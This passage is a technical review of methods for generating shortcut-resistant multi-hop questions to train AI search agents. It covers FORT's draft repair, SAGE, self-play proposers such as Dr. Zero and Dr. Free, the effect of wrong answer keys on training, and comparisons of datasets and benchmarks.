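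Replacing an exact number with a range makes a clue harder to search for, but also makes it true of more candidates. Arithmetic encoding, which describes the number by its mathematical properties, mainly makes the clue harder to search for. For example, only around 1% of five-digit numbers are primes whose digits sum to 20, so this description still excludes nearly every wrong candidate, but searching for it would match hardly any web page. An agent can use such a clue only to check a candidate it has already found.

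Contrastive exclusion depends on definitions. If North America means Canada, the United States and Mexico, the clue in the table identifies Canada. If the term also includes Central America and the Caribbean, about twenty countries fit the clue.

### Testing a draft and repairing it

A strong search agent attempts every FORT draft, because neither the graph nor the wording shows what a search engine will return. If the agent succeeds in fewer than 30 retrieval calls, the draft counts as shortcut-prone. The repair then replaces clues that share a page, removes facts that are too specific, or hides more names and values. If the agent named the answer before finding evidence for it, the repair changes the starting entity or the path of evidence. If the agent fails, the draft is presumed to be ambiguous or too vague, and the repair narrows the clues or restores missing ones. The agent then attempts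 the new version. Each draft gets at most one round of repair.

One draft question that is prone to shortcuts asks who directed a film. The clues are that the runtime in minutes has three digits that sum to 10, the protagonists launch business schemes and a scam that grows to involve large sums, and the composer plays a keyboard instrument. Another clue is that, in the year the film was released, the Soviet Union shot down a target in an incident that began at a place with four runways. This fits Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which left New York's Kennedy airport in 1983. An agent that identifies the flight knows the year and can search the films of 1983 for a matching runtime and plot.

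The repaired version mentions only "a certain country during the Cold War" and "a certain international airport". Several incidents now fit, so other years are possible, such as 1973, when Israel shot down a Libyan airliner, and 1988, when the US Navy shot down an Iranian one. The digits of the runtime must now sum to a multiple of five. This changes less than it seems to, because it only raises the number of possible runtimes between 100 and 199 minutes from ten to twenty. The clues about the plot and the composer stay the same.

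The repair makes the shortcut less reliable but doesn't remove it. Flight 007 is one of the best-known incidents of its kind, so a model might still try 1983 first. The description of the film also has to rule out similar films from the other years, since one of them could now be a second right answer.

Another draft, about a government minister, had the opposite problem, with clues so broad that they also fitted an unrelated person. For example, it placed the headquarters of the minister's party in "a certain European capital". The revised question placed the headquarters in the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, and it also narrowed a founding date and a region.

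Repair fixed 70% of the shortcut-prone drafts. Solving them took an average of 55.6 calls, up from 28.7, and their average answer hit time rose from 5.4 to 12.1 rounds. The answer-before-evidence rate fell only from 15.7% to 12.4%, probably because rewording a question does little to stop a model from answering from memory. Of the drafts that the agent had failed to solve, 40% became solvable, taking an average of 87.2 calls.

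These figures probably overstate the effect of repair. The number of calls varies between attempts, and the method selects drafts on which the agent happened to finish quickly, so a second attempt at the same drafts would take more calls on average even without repair. The agent would also solve some of the unsolved drafts on a second attempt. The comparison has no control group of drafts that the agent attempted again without repair. The 30-call threshold only triggers a repair, so a draft that still falls below it afterwards can stay in the dataset.

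### Harder questions and valid ones

To check whether the questions remained valid, three annotators reviewed 50 drafts that had passed without repair and 100 that had been successfully repaired, of which 50 had been shortcut-prone and 50 unsolved. They read the old and new versions of each repaired draft without knowing which was which. The table gives percentages.

| Drafts | Correct answer | Supported by sources | Only one answer | Unambiguous wording |
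|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without repair | 96 | 96 | 94 | 92 |
| Shortcut-prone, before repair | 98 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| Shortcut-prone, after repair | 94 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Unsolved, before repair | 88 | 86 | 72 | 74 |
| Unsolved, after repair | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 |

Repair made the unsolved drafts much better, but five of the 50 still had more than one valid answer. Repairing shortcuts made questions slightly worse on all four measures. Each question counts for two percentage points, so any one of these drops could be chance, but vaguer clues would be expected to lower all four.

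The audit also shows that an unsolved draft is often sound. Of the 50 unsolved drafts in the sample, 36 had only one valid answer before repair, and the agent had not found it. Narrowing the clues in such a draft makes a good hard question easier.

### What a wrong answer key does to training

*A²Search* (2025) reports that 27.6% of the training questions in MuSiQue, an older multi-hop dataset, have more than one valid answer. When a trained search agent attempted such a question several times, it gave different answers, and some of them were supported by evidence but missing from the answer key. The paper's method automatically collects and verifies these alternatives, and trains the agent to give several answers where the evidence supports them.

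*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses when errors in the reward slow training down and when they reverse it. The result depends on

$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of right answers that earn the reward and FPR is the share of wrong answers that do. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear and the errors mainly cost time. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers spread until they dominate.

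Suppose a question has five valid answers, the agent finds each of them equally often, and the key lists only one. A fifth of the right answers earn the reward and no wrong ones do, so $J$ is 0.2. Training on this question is slow but pushes the agent in the right direction. If the key is wrong, no right answer earns the reward and some wrong ones may, which would make $J$ negative.

Wrong answer keys seem to limit how accurate a model becomes, as well as slowing its training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on 12,769 problems whose reference answers were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than that of the same model trained with correct answers, and no better than that of a model rewarded only for formatting its answer properly. Even with 10% wrong answers, accuracy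 fell by 1.5%. Further training brought no improvement.

The wrong answers in this experiment came from the model itself, which made them easy for it to reproduce. When trained on them, the model earned 149% more reward than when trained on correct answers, but it explored less and its responses became shorter. Human errors in training data also did harm. When Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples for writing database queries, accuracy rose by 5.7% to 12.1% across five models.

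They did not test search agents. The worst errors for search agents would probably be those that both the question writer and the agent are likely to make, such as confusing an obscure person with a better-known namesake. FORT's developers fine-tune only on successful trajectories, so a wrong answer key reaches the agent only if the teacher model gives the same wrong answer.

### Writing to a target difficulty

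*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a search agent's attempts to guide the question writer towards a chosen difficulty. The writer, a language model with its own search tool, starts from a random Wikipedia page and a target of three to seven searches. The search agent attempts the draft question four times. The draft passes if at least one attempt matches the writer's answer and no matching attempt uses fewer searches than the target. Otherwise the writer receives the logs of its own searches and the agent's, and rewrites the question.

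In one case, the first draft of the question asked for the date of a book sale by the publisher Muktodhara that started a book fair in Bangladesh. The second draft withheld the names of the publisher and the fair, as FORT does. It described the publisher's founder as someone who set up a publishing house in Kolkata during the Bangladesh Liberation War. The agent then needed four searches, which was the target.

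Three rounds of feedback raised the share of drafts that passed from 18% to 50%. But three rounds of replacing failed drafts with new ones, without feedback, raised it to 47%. Most of the improvement therefore came from testing and trying again, although feedback helped more when the target was high.

A model also compared the writer's and agent's logs to find why drafts were too easy. In 35% of cases one document contained several of the required facts, in 31% the question was too specific, and in 21% a single query retrieved several of the required documents. The other 13% only looked complex. These figures roughly indicate how common the shortcuts in FORT's list are, at least in questions a model writes from Wikipedia without special safeguards.

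In 74% of the drafts that the search agent failed to confirm, the agent had missed the right page or made another error. The writer had made a mistake in 19%, and the other 7% were ambiguous. Like FORT's audit, this suggests that many unsolved questions are sound. Xu and colleagues discard every unsolved question, so the agent's ability limits how hard the remaining questions can be.

Training on harder questions did not always produce a better agent. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained on questions from two rounds of feedback scored 32.3% on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions written by people. Questions from a third round were harder, but an agent trained on them scored 28.1%.

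### Checking for memory and for missing steps

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) introduces DuetQA, a training set of about 5,000 questions designed to require web search. Each question includes at least one fact from after the start of 2024. GPT-4o then makes the wording vaguer, turning the University of Florida into "a major southeastern university" and 1% into "negligible". The second change goes too far, because an agent can check whether a figure is below 1% but not whether it is negligible.

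The developers keep a question only if o3 and o4-mini, both with web search, give the same correct answer and GPT-4o without search fails. Requiring the two models to agree gives some protection against questions with several answers, although one of them wrote the question. The GPT-4o condition is weaker because GPT-4o is less capable than o3, so its failure doesn't show that o3 would have failed without search. It also doesn't rule out questions that need only one search.

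Another check is to test whether the finished question still requires the steps its writer planned. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply this check to a benchmark of 889 multi-hop questions that have no valid answer, designed to test whether agents notice that there is none. A model compares each question's final wording with the hidden path of linked facts and counts only the links that the wording would force a solver to follow. People checked 89 of the questions and found the count exact in 85.

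One of the benchmark's questions describes the Olympics, without naming them, as a leading competition with summer and winter events, in which Eritrea made its debut in Sydney. A solver can recognise the Olympics from this description without looking up Eritrea.

The check would take little effort to run on training questions because it requires no searching, but without searching it can't detect when clues share a page. It would probably count two links in the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, even though a reader of HotpotQA's ten paragraphs can skip the first link.

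### One solver and one search tool

Passing a test based on attempts shows only that particular models, using a particular search tool, found no shortcut in the draft. Deng and colleagues ran two agents on the same 200 questions from OpenSeeker, an open training dataset. In its successful attempts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 50.2 calls on average, and the answer first appeared after 2.5 rounds. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a weaker model, made 84.7 calls, and the answer appeared after 9.3 rounds. With a threshold of 30 calls, which drafts need repair would therefore depend on which agent did the testing.

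A single attempt can also miss a shortcut that the same agent would find in another attempt. If an agent takes a shortcut in 30% of its attempts, one attempt misses it 70% of the time and four independent attempts all miss it 24% of the time. SAGE's four attempts are therefore a better test than one. But attempts by the same model tend to overlook the same things, so adding a different model may reveal more than adding another attempt.

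A question's difficulty also depends on the search tool. SAGE's agent searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and saw three passages per query, so a question that needed five searches there might need only one on the open web. A question that passes on today's web can also become easy if someone later publishes a page that collects its facts. Developers can repeat the tests with newer models and tools. Xu and colleagues suggest also improving the question writer and the search agent together, so that the tests become harder as the agent learns.

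## Training a model to write questions that need all their evidence

In self-play, developers train the question writer, called the proposer, together with the search agent, called the solver. The solver's results determine the proposer's reward, so the questions can get harder as the solver improves. SAGE also uses a search agent's attempts, but to revise the writer's drafts rather than to train the writer.

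*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared training both the proposer and the solver with training only the solver. With a fixed proposer, the solver was soon answering about 90% of its training questions correctly, but its scores on two separate tests rose and then fell. Its average across seven question-answering datasets increased from 41.5% before training to 44.2%. When both roles were trained, the same 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.5%.

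### Rewarding the proposer for difficulty

In Search Self-play, the proposer starts from a given answer, searches for facts about it, and writes a question. Its reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail. By itself, this would reward questions with a wrong answer key, because the solver can never get them right. So before the scored attempts, the solver tries to answer each question using only the proposer's search results, and the software discards the question if the solver fails.

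The proposer can still get around this check. For example, if it has retrieved five biographies, it can ask who was born first. A solver given the biographies only needs to compare dates, but one that has to search can't know which five people the question means. Lu and colleagues made this trick harder by mixing four unrelated documents into the check, which raised average accuracy on multi-hop datasets from 38.2% to 41.6%. With seven unrelated documents, accuracy fell to 35.9%.

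The check shows that the proposer's documents are sufficient to answer the question, but not that all of them are necessary. If one of six documents contains the answer, the question passes, and it can then earn a high reward because that document is hard to find.

Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, removed the need for a list of answers. Their proposer receives a Wikipedia passage and a required number of hops. The prompt tells it to make one search fewer than the number of hops and to write a question in which no step can be skipped. If $k$ of the solver's $n$ attempts are right, the proposer earns

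$$r = \frac{n-k}{n-1}\quad\text{if } 0<k<n,\qquad r=0\ \text{otherwise}$$

With five attempts, the reward is 1 when one is right, 0.75 when two are, 0.5 when three are, and 0.25 when four are. Questions that the solver always or never answers correctly earn nothing, which discourages trivial questions and wrong answer keys. The proposer can earn up to 0.5 more for correct formatting and valid tool calls. The reward doesn't depend on how many documents the solver needed.

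### Hard questions that need only one passage

*SearchMaster* (2026), which describes another self-play method, objects that a solver's success rate shows only whether it answered correctly, not whether the task required more than a shallow lookup. A question can be hard because its only supporting passage is obscure, because its wording is vague, or because the answer key accepts only one form of the answer.

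In *Dr. Free*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens. They reproduced Dr. Zero with two base models and had each proposer write 33,923 questions.

| | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions labelled as multi-hop | 20,201 | 20,321 |
| Share written without any search | 99.995% | 84.7% |
| Share with the answer in the starting passage | 96.4% | 83.9% |

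The smaller model used search for only one of its 20,201 multi-hop questions. The larger model searched more often, but it searched less for questions labelled three-hop or four-hop than for those labelled two-hop. One supposed four-hop question asks which beach an Australian battalion landed on during the invasion of Lae, and the answer, Red Beach, is in the starting passage.

Another question, labelled as two-hop, asks what range of speeds a film camera can record at in a certain format. The expected answer is "1 to 60 frame/s". Dr. Zero scores answers by exact match, so a solver that found the right page and wrote "1 to 60 frames per second" would fail. The proposer could earn a high reward for such a question even though the only difficulty was matching the notation.

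The audit covers reproductions by a team with a competing method, and the original proposer may have searched more than the reproduced ones. Yue and colleagues print one example each of a two-, three- and four-hop question, and the proposer searched in all three. But a question can still be answerable without a search when the proposer used one to write it. In the two-hop example, the proposer read about the carbon content of steel, searched once, and asked which formula based on the carbon equivalent predicts whether a spot weld will fail. Its answer was "The carbon equivalent formula", which is already in the wording of the question.

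The original results are also consistent with the audit. Dr. Zero's 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.6%, nearly the same as Search-R1's 32.7%, although it trained without any human-written questions. It did better than Search-R1 on all three single-fact datasets and worse on all four multi-hop ones. Raising the share of supposedly multi-hop training questions from 60% to 75% lowered its overall average slightly, to 31.4%. If most of those questions needed only one passage, raising their share would probably not help.

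### Giving the proposer a path or a quotation

Two other methods add evidence to self-play but keep the reward for difficulty. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.3% of the questions from early Search Self-play training passed its validity check. So they gave the proposer a path of three to seven links from Wikidata, with some misleading side branches, and asked it to write a question about the entity at the end of the path.

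A path gives the proposer coherent material for a question, but the solver may not need to follow the path to answer it. One of the paper's examples starts from a Sri Lankan-born journalist, then leads through a university in Sydney, the director of one of its institutes, and the law school where the director studied. The solver must name the school's first dean, who "is credited with introducing the case method of legal education". That last clue alone identifies Christopher Columbus Langdell, and many lawyers could answer from memory, although Wu and colleagues say the solver has to follow every step.

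Their method also uses the path to give the solver partial credit. A wrong answer earns a reward of up to 0.3, depending on how many of the path's other entities the solver names in its reasoning. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the paths raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 55.2%, and partial credit raised it to 56.1%. In *Chaining the Evidence*, by contrast, partial credit for wrong answers lowered accuracy. The two experiments used different questions and measured progress differently, so they don't show whether partial credit helps in general.

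In *EVE-Agent*, Arai and Ichikawa (2026) argue that search agents should not train on self-generated examples without verifiable evidence. Their proposer supplies a word-for-word quotation with each question and answer, and they reward it according to how much the quotation improves a solver's accuracy. They report large gains in answers that are both correct and supported by evidence. A person can also inspect the quotation, which makes errors in the training data easier to find. But the proposer can still earn a high reward for a question that needs only one passage, because a quotation from that passage may be all the solver needs.

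### How Dr. Free measures the need for evidence

Qian and colleagues replace the difficulty reward with a direct test of whether a model assigns the answer a higher probability when given all the evidence than when given only part of it.

The method starts with random walks of one to three links between Wikidata entities that have Wikipedia articles. Filters remove walks that return to an earlier entity or pass through one with an ambiguous name. The filters allow only about 40 kinds of relation, chosen because they usually lead to one answer, such as a book's author or a company's headquarters. But the list also includes occupations and awards, and many people have several of those. Finally, the method checks that the starting passage mentions the next entity and that a search for each intermediate entity finds the article about the one after it.

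The proposer receives the chain and its passages, so it doesn't need to search. It may name only the first entity, and it must describe each intermediate entity through the one before it. The answer is the last entity.

To score the question, the software gives a model the question $q$, some text $c$ and the correct answer. The model doesn't write anything. The software reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer (a word or part of a word), given the tokens before it, and averages the logarithms:

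$$L(c)=\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_N}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_1$ to $p_N$ are the probabilities that the scoring model assigns to them given $q$ and $c$. Dividing by $N$ prevents long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. The closer the result is to zero, the more likely the answer.

For a multi-hop question, the software calculates this value with all the passages in the chain ($c_{\text{full}}$) and with each of the following shortcut contexts.

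| Text given to the scoring model | Shortcut it tests |
|---|---|
| None | Answering from memory |
| The starting passage | Answering without a search |
| The results of one search using the question itself | Answering after a single query |
| Each passage in the chain, one at a time | Answering from a single page |

If $B$ is the set of these contexts, the gain is

$$g=L(c_{\text{full}})-\max_{b\in B}L(b)$$

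Using the maximum means one good shortcut is enough to remove the gain, however badly the others do. For a single-hop question, the software compares having the results of one search with having no text.

The gain then becomes a reward between 0 and 3:

$$s=3\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(0,g)}{3}\right)$$

The proposer receives this reward only if its output contains a reasoning block, a question and an answer, and the answer matches the end of the chain and does not appear in the question. For a multi-hop question, the answer must also appear in a passage other than the starting one. A correctly formatted question earns another 0.2, and one with minor faults earns part of that.

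Suppose the full evidence gives an answer a value of −0.4, or a typical probability of 0.67 per token. In one question, the starting passage contains a strong hint and gives −0.6, or 0.55 per token. If that is the best shortcut, the gain is 0.2 and the reward is about 0.2. In another question, the best shortcut gives −2.4, or 0.09 per token, so the gain is 2.0 and the reward is about 1.75. Adding the formatting reward brings the totals to 0.4 and 1.95. Training compares questions with the same number of hops, so it would strongly favour the second question.

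The gain can also be negative. For a question that leads from Lake Ontario to the Saint Lawrence, the scoring model assigned the answer a higher probability when given the starting passage alone than when given the whole chain, and the gain was −0.953. If the starting passage had not been included among the shortcuts, the gain would have been +1.422 and the proposer would have received a large reward.

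### Better questions and better agents

Qian and colleagues tested for remaining shortcuts by giving GPT-4o 100 two- and three-hop questions from each of three methods. It had to answer them using each kind of partial evidence, without the answer key. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly.

| Method | No text | Starting passage | One search | Any single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
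| Dr. Zero | 17 | 81 | 65 | 88 |
| Dr. Free's chains with a difficulty reward | 48 | 20 | 45 | 51 |
| Dr. Free | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Chains reduced the number of questions that could be answered from the starting passage, but GPT-4o could answer nearly half of the resulting questions from memory. GPT-4o has memorized far more than the small solver that determined the difficulty reward, so it could easily answer some questions that were hard for the solver.

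The agents improved too. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Dr. Free averaged 37.5% on the seven datasets, compared with 32.6% for Dr. Zero. The whole improvement came from the multi-hop datasets, where the average rose from 22.0% to 31.5%, while the average on the single-fact datasets fell by about a point. The next table shows the results when Qian and colleagues changed one part of the method.

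| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 37.5% |
| Difficulty reward instead | 34.3% |
| Both rewards | 34.0% |
| No chains, proposer searches | 33.5% |
| Chains, but no training of the proposer | 30.6% |
| Without the one-search comparison | 36.0% |
| Without the no-text comparison | 33.0% |
| Without the single-passage comparisons | 32.1% |
| Without the starting-passage comparison | 31.6% |

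The main figure of 37.5% comes from the best of three training runs, which averaged 37.1%. The worst run reached 36.4%, so the advantage over the difficulty reward is unlikely to be due to chance.

Three of the four versions with a missing comparison did worse than the version with the ordinary difficulty reward. A proposer can apparently learn to write questions with whichever shortcut the reward doesn't penalise. The choice of comparisons therefore matters, because a shortcut the designers overlooked could do similar harm.

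Dr. Free outperformed Dr. Zero with all five base models tested, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. Comparisons with the other self-play methods are less reliable. Qian and colleagues list Dr. Zero at 37.2% and Search Self-play at 35.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model, but their figures come from papers with different set-ups. Wu and colleagues, who accept answers with the same meaning instead of requiring an exact match, list Search Self-play at 47.1% and Dr. Zero at 45.1%.

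The new reward also takes much less computing time. Dr. Zero runs five complete solver attempts for every question the proposer writes, while Dr. Free only runs a fixed answer through the scoring model a few times. Fifty updates of the 3-billion-parameter proposer took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88, and proposer training was more than seven times as fast for every base model. Training the solver still requires running searches, so a full round of training was only 2.6 times as fast, at 8.6 hours instead of 22.

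### Shortcuts that the reward doesn't test

The audit tests the same four kinds of shortcut that the reward penalises, so it is a favourable test for Dr. Free. However, it uses a different model and requires that model to produce an answer instead of measuring a probability, so the low rates aren't just a product of the scoring model. Neither the reward nor the audit tests pairs of passages, so a three-hop question could earn a high reward even if two of its passages were enough to answer it.

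The audit also never gives GPT-4o all the evidence. A question that makes no sense would count as free of shortcuts, because GPT-4o couldn't answer it from any part of the evidence. One of the paper's examples begins "Which family of the payload specialist that flew on STS-41-D?" and has the answer "Walker family". The agents' better scores suggest that most questions are usable, but they don't show how many are faulty.

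Another example begins "Who is the creator of the James Bond novels" and then mentions an airport and an Olympic athlete's country. Anyone who knows that Ian Fleming wrote them can ignore the rest. The reward for such a question should be close to zero, but a low reward only makes the proposer less likely to write similar questions. A developer could also drop every question whose gain is below a threshold before training the solver.

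The reward no longer depends on whether the solver succeeds, but it still depends on a model. The scorer is the untrained model in the first round and the previous round's solver in later rounds. When Qian and colleagues kept the untrained model as the scorer in the second round, the solver earned more reward in training, but its accuracy on separate questions fell from 36.3% to 24.3%. With the updated scorer, accuracy stayed at about 37%.

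All these experiments used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and chains of at most four links. Adding four-link chains lowered Dr. Free's average from 37.5% to 34.9%, perhaps because the proposer could no longer write clear questions about them. FORT's questions require much longer searches. As with SAGE's questions, a question that needs several Wikipedia passages may need only one page on the open web, and this comparison wouldn't detect that. The calculation also needs one short, fixed answer, so self-play for research reports requires a different reward.

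## Whether shortcut-resistant questions train better agents

FORT's safeguards are worthwhile only if they make an agent search longer before it finds the answer, and if training on the resulting trajectories produces a better agent. Deng and colleagues tested both conditions.

### Seven datasets compared

They sampled 200 questions each from FORT and six public training datasets, then ran the same solver on all of them with the same search tool and budget. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, starting with the dataset whose answers appeared earliest. Accuracy covers all 200 questions, and the other columns cover only the successful attempts.

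| Dataset | Hit time (rounds) | Calls | Answer before evidence (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.3 | 49.5 |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1 | 97.5 |
| MiroVerse-Voyager | 5.9 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 99.0 |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9 | 67.5 |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4 | 94.0 |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8 | 59.5 |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7 | 60.5 |

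The solver answered about 60% of the questions in each of FORT and REDSearcher. On FORT it made 50% more calls, and the answer first appeared 2.5 times as late. FORT had an advantage on these measures because its developers had already used them to find and repair weak drafts. Its questions still contain many specific clues. For an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.5 judged that 40% of the clues in 200 solved FORT questions each left only one or two plausible candidates.

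FORT did not stand out in how often the solver answered correctly before seeing evidence. Its rate corresponds to 13 of 121 successful attempts, and REDSearcher's to 14 of 119. InfoSeek, one of the easiest datasets, had the lowest rate. These results are partly due to the measure counting only successful attempts. When a question is hard to answer by searching, more searches fail, so remembered answers make up a larger share of the successes. But the datasets also differ when failures are included. The solver answered correctly before seeing evidence in about 22% of all attempts on OpenSeeker, 6% on FORT and 2% on InfoSeek.

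The number of calls is a poor substitute for the hit time. The solver made almost the same number of calls on DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K, but the answer appeared after 15.5 rounds in one and 3.4 in the other. The mismatch is even clearer on OpenSeeker, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 50.2 calls but had a hit time of only 2.5 rounds.

In *OpenSeeker*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) build a dataset of 10,300 English and 1,400 Chinese examples. They start from a random web page, collect pages it links to, and write a question whose answer is the first page's main topic. They then replace names with vaguer descriptions. They keep a question if a strong model fails to answer it without tools but succeeds when given the facts behind it.

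Neither test involves searching, so neither can detect when a single query finds the answer. The design may even make this shortcut more likely, because a page about the answer probably mentions many of the things it links to and so supports several clues.

### What the length of a search shows

Liu and colleagues studied how six agents searched on BrowseComp-Plus. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of searches found no new supporting documents, even counting any pages opened afterwards. The agents usually found the useful documents early. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, mainly because the agents kept searching long after they had stopped finding anything new.

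The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33. Across the six agents, accuracy correlated strongly with the share of supporting documents found in the first 25 searches (0.99), but only weakly with the amount of text the agent had accumulated (0.16).

Six agents are too few to establish a correlation, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions, only some agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer. Those agents were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. When agents disagreed about the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. A long search may therefore mean either that the question is hard or that the agent is searching badly.

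*SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search tasks, reports the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy in systems that searched more. But one of those systems, GPT-5.1-search, averaged fewer than two searches per question. More searching presumably helps a system that hardly searches, whereas Liu and colleagues' agents already searched a lot. *SciExplore* also found that adding hops to a question did not consistently make it harder.

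The ranking of datasets by trajectory length depends on whether one counts steps or tool calls. *OpenSeeker-v2* (2026) lists an average of 36.0 steps for REDSearcher's trajectories and 47.0 for OpenSeeker's. *PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 65.1 tool calls for REDSearcher and 47.0 for OpenSeeker. The order may reverse because one step can contain several calls.

### Four training sets of the same size

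Length is an ambiguous measure, so a fair test of FORT's questions has to hold it constant. Deng and colleagues came close to this with four training sets of 3,000 trajectories each. Three came from the pooled questions of the six public datasets, and the fourth came from FORT. The questions in the first three sets took an average of 30, 65 and 100 calls to solve, respectively. All four sets used the same teacher model, search environment, base model and training recipe. The table describes each training set and gives the resulting agent's score on BrowseComp.

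| Source of questions | Calls | Hit time | Answer before evidence (%) | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 30.0 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 55.7 |
| Public datasets | 65.0 | 7.6 | 13.4 | 59.7 |
| Public datasets | 100.0 | 10.7 | 16.1 | 60.7 |
| FORT | 100.0 | 18.9 | 9.2 | 63.9 |

Lengthening trajectories from 30 to 65 calls added 4.0 points, but going from 65 to 100 added only 1.0. At 100 calls, replacing the public questions with FORT's added another 3.2 points.

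To judge whether 3.2 points could be chance, suppose that each agent attempted all 1,266 BrowseComp questions once. The standard error of a score near 60% is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{1266}}\approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. A difference of 3.2 or more, in either direction, would then arise by chance about one time in ten.

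This makes the result look weaker than it is, because both agents faced the same questions and probably got many of the same ones right and wrong. If their results differed on a quarter of the questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.4 points, and chance would produce such a gap about one time in forty. But this accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test. Training the same model again on the same data would also give a somewhat different score, and the comparison has only one score per training set.

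If the gain is real, fewer shortcuts may not fully explain it. FORT's topics and sources differ from those of the other datasets, and its questions may be more or less accurate. They also resemble BrowseComp's in their obscure targets and indirect clues, so an agent could improve by getting used to this kind of question, whether or not the training questions had shortcuts.

Matching the average length may introduce another difference. The teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, typically needs about 50 calls for an OpenSeeker question, so a set of public questions that averages 100 calls probably includes many unusually long searches. Liu and colleagues found that the agent has often lost its way in such searches. FORT's questions normally take about 100 calls, so its set could contain more typical searches. Some of the 3.2 points may therefore come from less wasteful examples.

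In the public data, the answer-before-evidence rate nearly doubled as the trajectories got longer, but the scores still rose. Any harm from imitating more early answers must therefore have been smaller than the benefit of the longer searches. Four training sets are too few to separate the effect of this rate from that of the hit time.

### Removing FORT's safeguards

Deng and colleagues also tested the effect of removing FORT's safeguards, which avoids comparing datasets from different developers. They removed six safeguards one after another: the starting cycles, the preference for obscure entities, the derived facts, the variety of sources, the preference for weak facts, and the fuzzing. They also removed three of these individually. Each version had 3,000 questions. The results come from a separate evaluation, so they are not comparable with those in the table of seven datasets.

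| Version | Solver accuracy (%) | Calls | Hit time | Answer before evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.2 | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7 |
| No preference for obscure entities | 72.0 | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| No derived facts | 67.3 | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| No fuzzing | 78.8 | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8 |
| None of the six safeguards | 92.0 | 30.7 | 4.5 | 26.1 |

Fuzzing had the largest effect of the three on the hit time, probably because an exact name or number gives the agent something to search for. Removing any one safeguard raised the answer-before-evidence rate by at most 2.6 points, but removing all six doubled it. The safeguards may partly substitute for one another. For example, a model that recognises a famous entity from an exact date might fail to do so if the entity were obscure or the date were vague.

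They then trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on trajectories from three of the versions. It scored 61.9% on BrowseComp after training on data from the full method, 58.1% when the data was made without the cycles, obscure entities and derived facts, and 54.9% when it was made without any of the six safeguards. The total drop of 7.0 points is well beyond sampling error.

But the training trajectories also became much shorter, falling from an average of 92.3 calls to 30.7. In the earlier experiment, training on public data with an average of 30 calls gave a score 5.0 points lower than training on public data with 100. If length mattered about as much here, it would account for about five of the 7.0 points. This is only a rough comparison between two experiments, but it suggests that the safeguards help largely by making searches longer. That is still a benefit of removing shortcuts, although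 a developer might get much of it by selecting harder questions from existing datasets.

Removing one safeguard at a time shows how each affects the solver, but Deng and colleagues did not report training an agent on the resulting versions. So it is unknown, for example, whether the extra checking that derived facts seem to require justifies the work of constructing those facts. Qian and colleagues' experiments with Dr. Free offer some independent support for removing shortcuts, though with much shorter chains of evidence.

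### The headline scores

Deng and colleagues trained the final agents, called FORT-Searcher, by fine-tuning three models on trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reinforcement learning. The table shows each model's score before and after training. xbench-DeepSearch questions require several steps of searching, and WideSearch questions ask for many facts at once.

| Base model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | WideSearch |
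|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 62.9 → 83.3 | 63.2 → 83.6 | 82.7 → 87.0 | 62.3 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.4 → 75.2 | 55.4 → 75.6 | 78.9 → 82.7 | 58.4 → 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.2 → 74.4 | 40.3 → 74.6 | 78.0 → 81.0 | 53.3 → 57.9 |

The improvements are largest on the two BrowseComp tests, which most resemble the training questions. The gains on xbench-DeepSearch are small. That test has two editions of only 100 questions each, according to *IterSynth* (2026), which describes another search agent, so a gain of three or four points on one edition could easily be chance.

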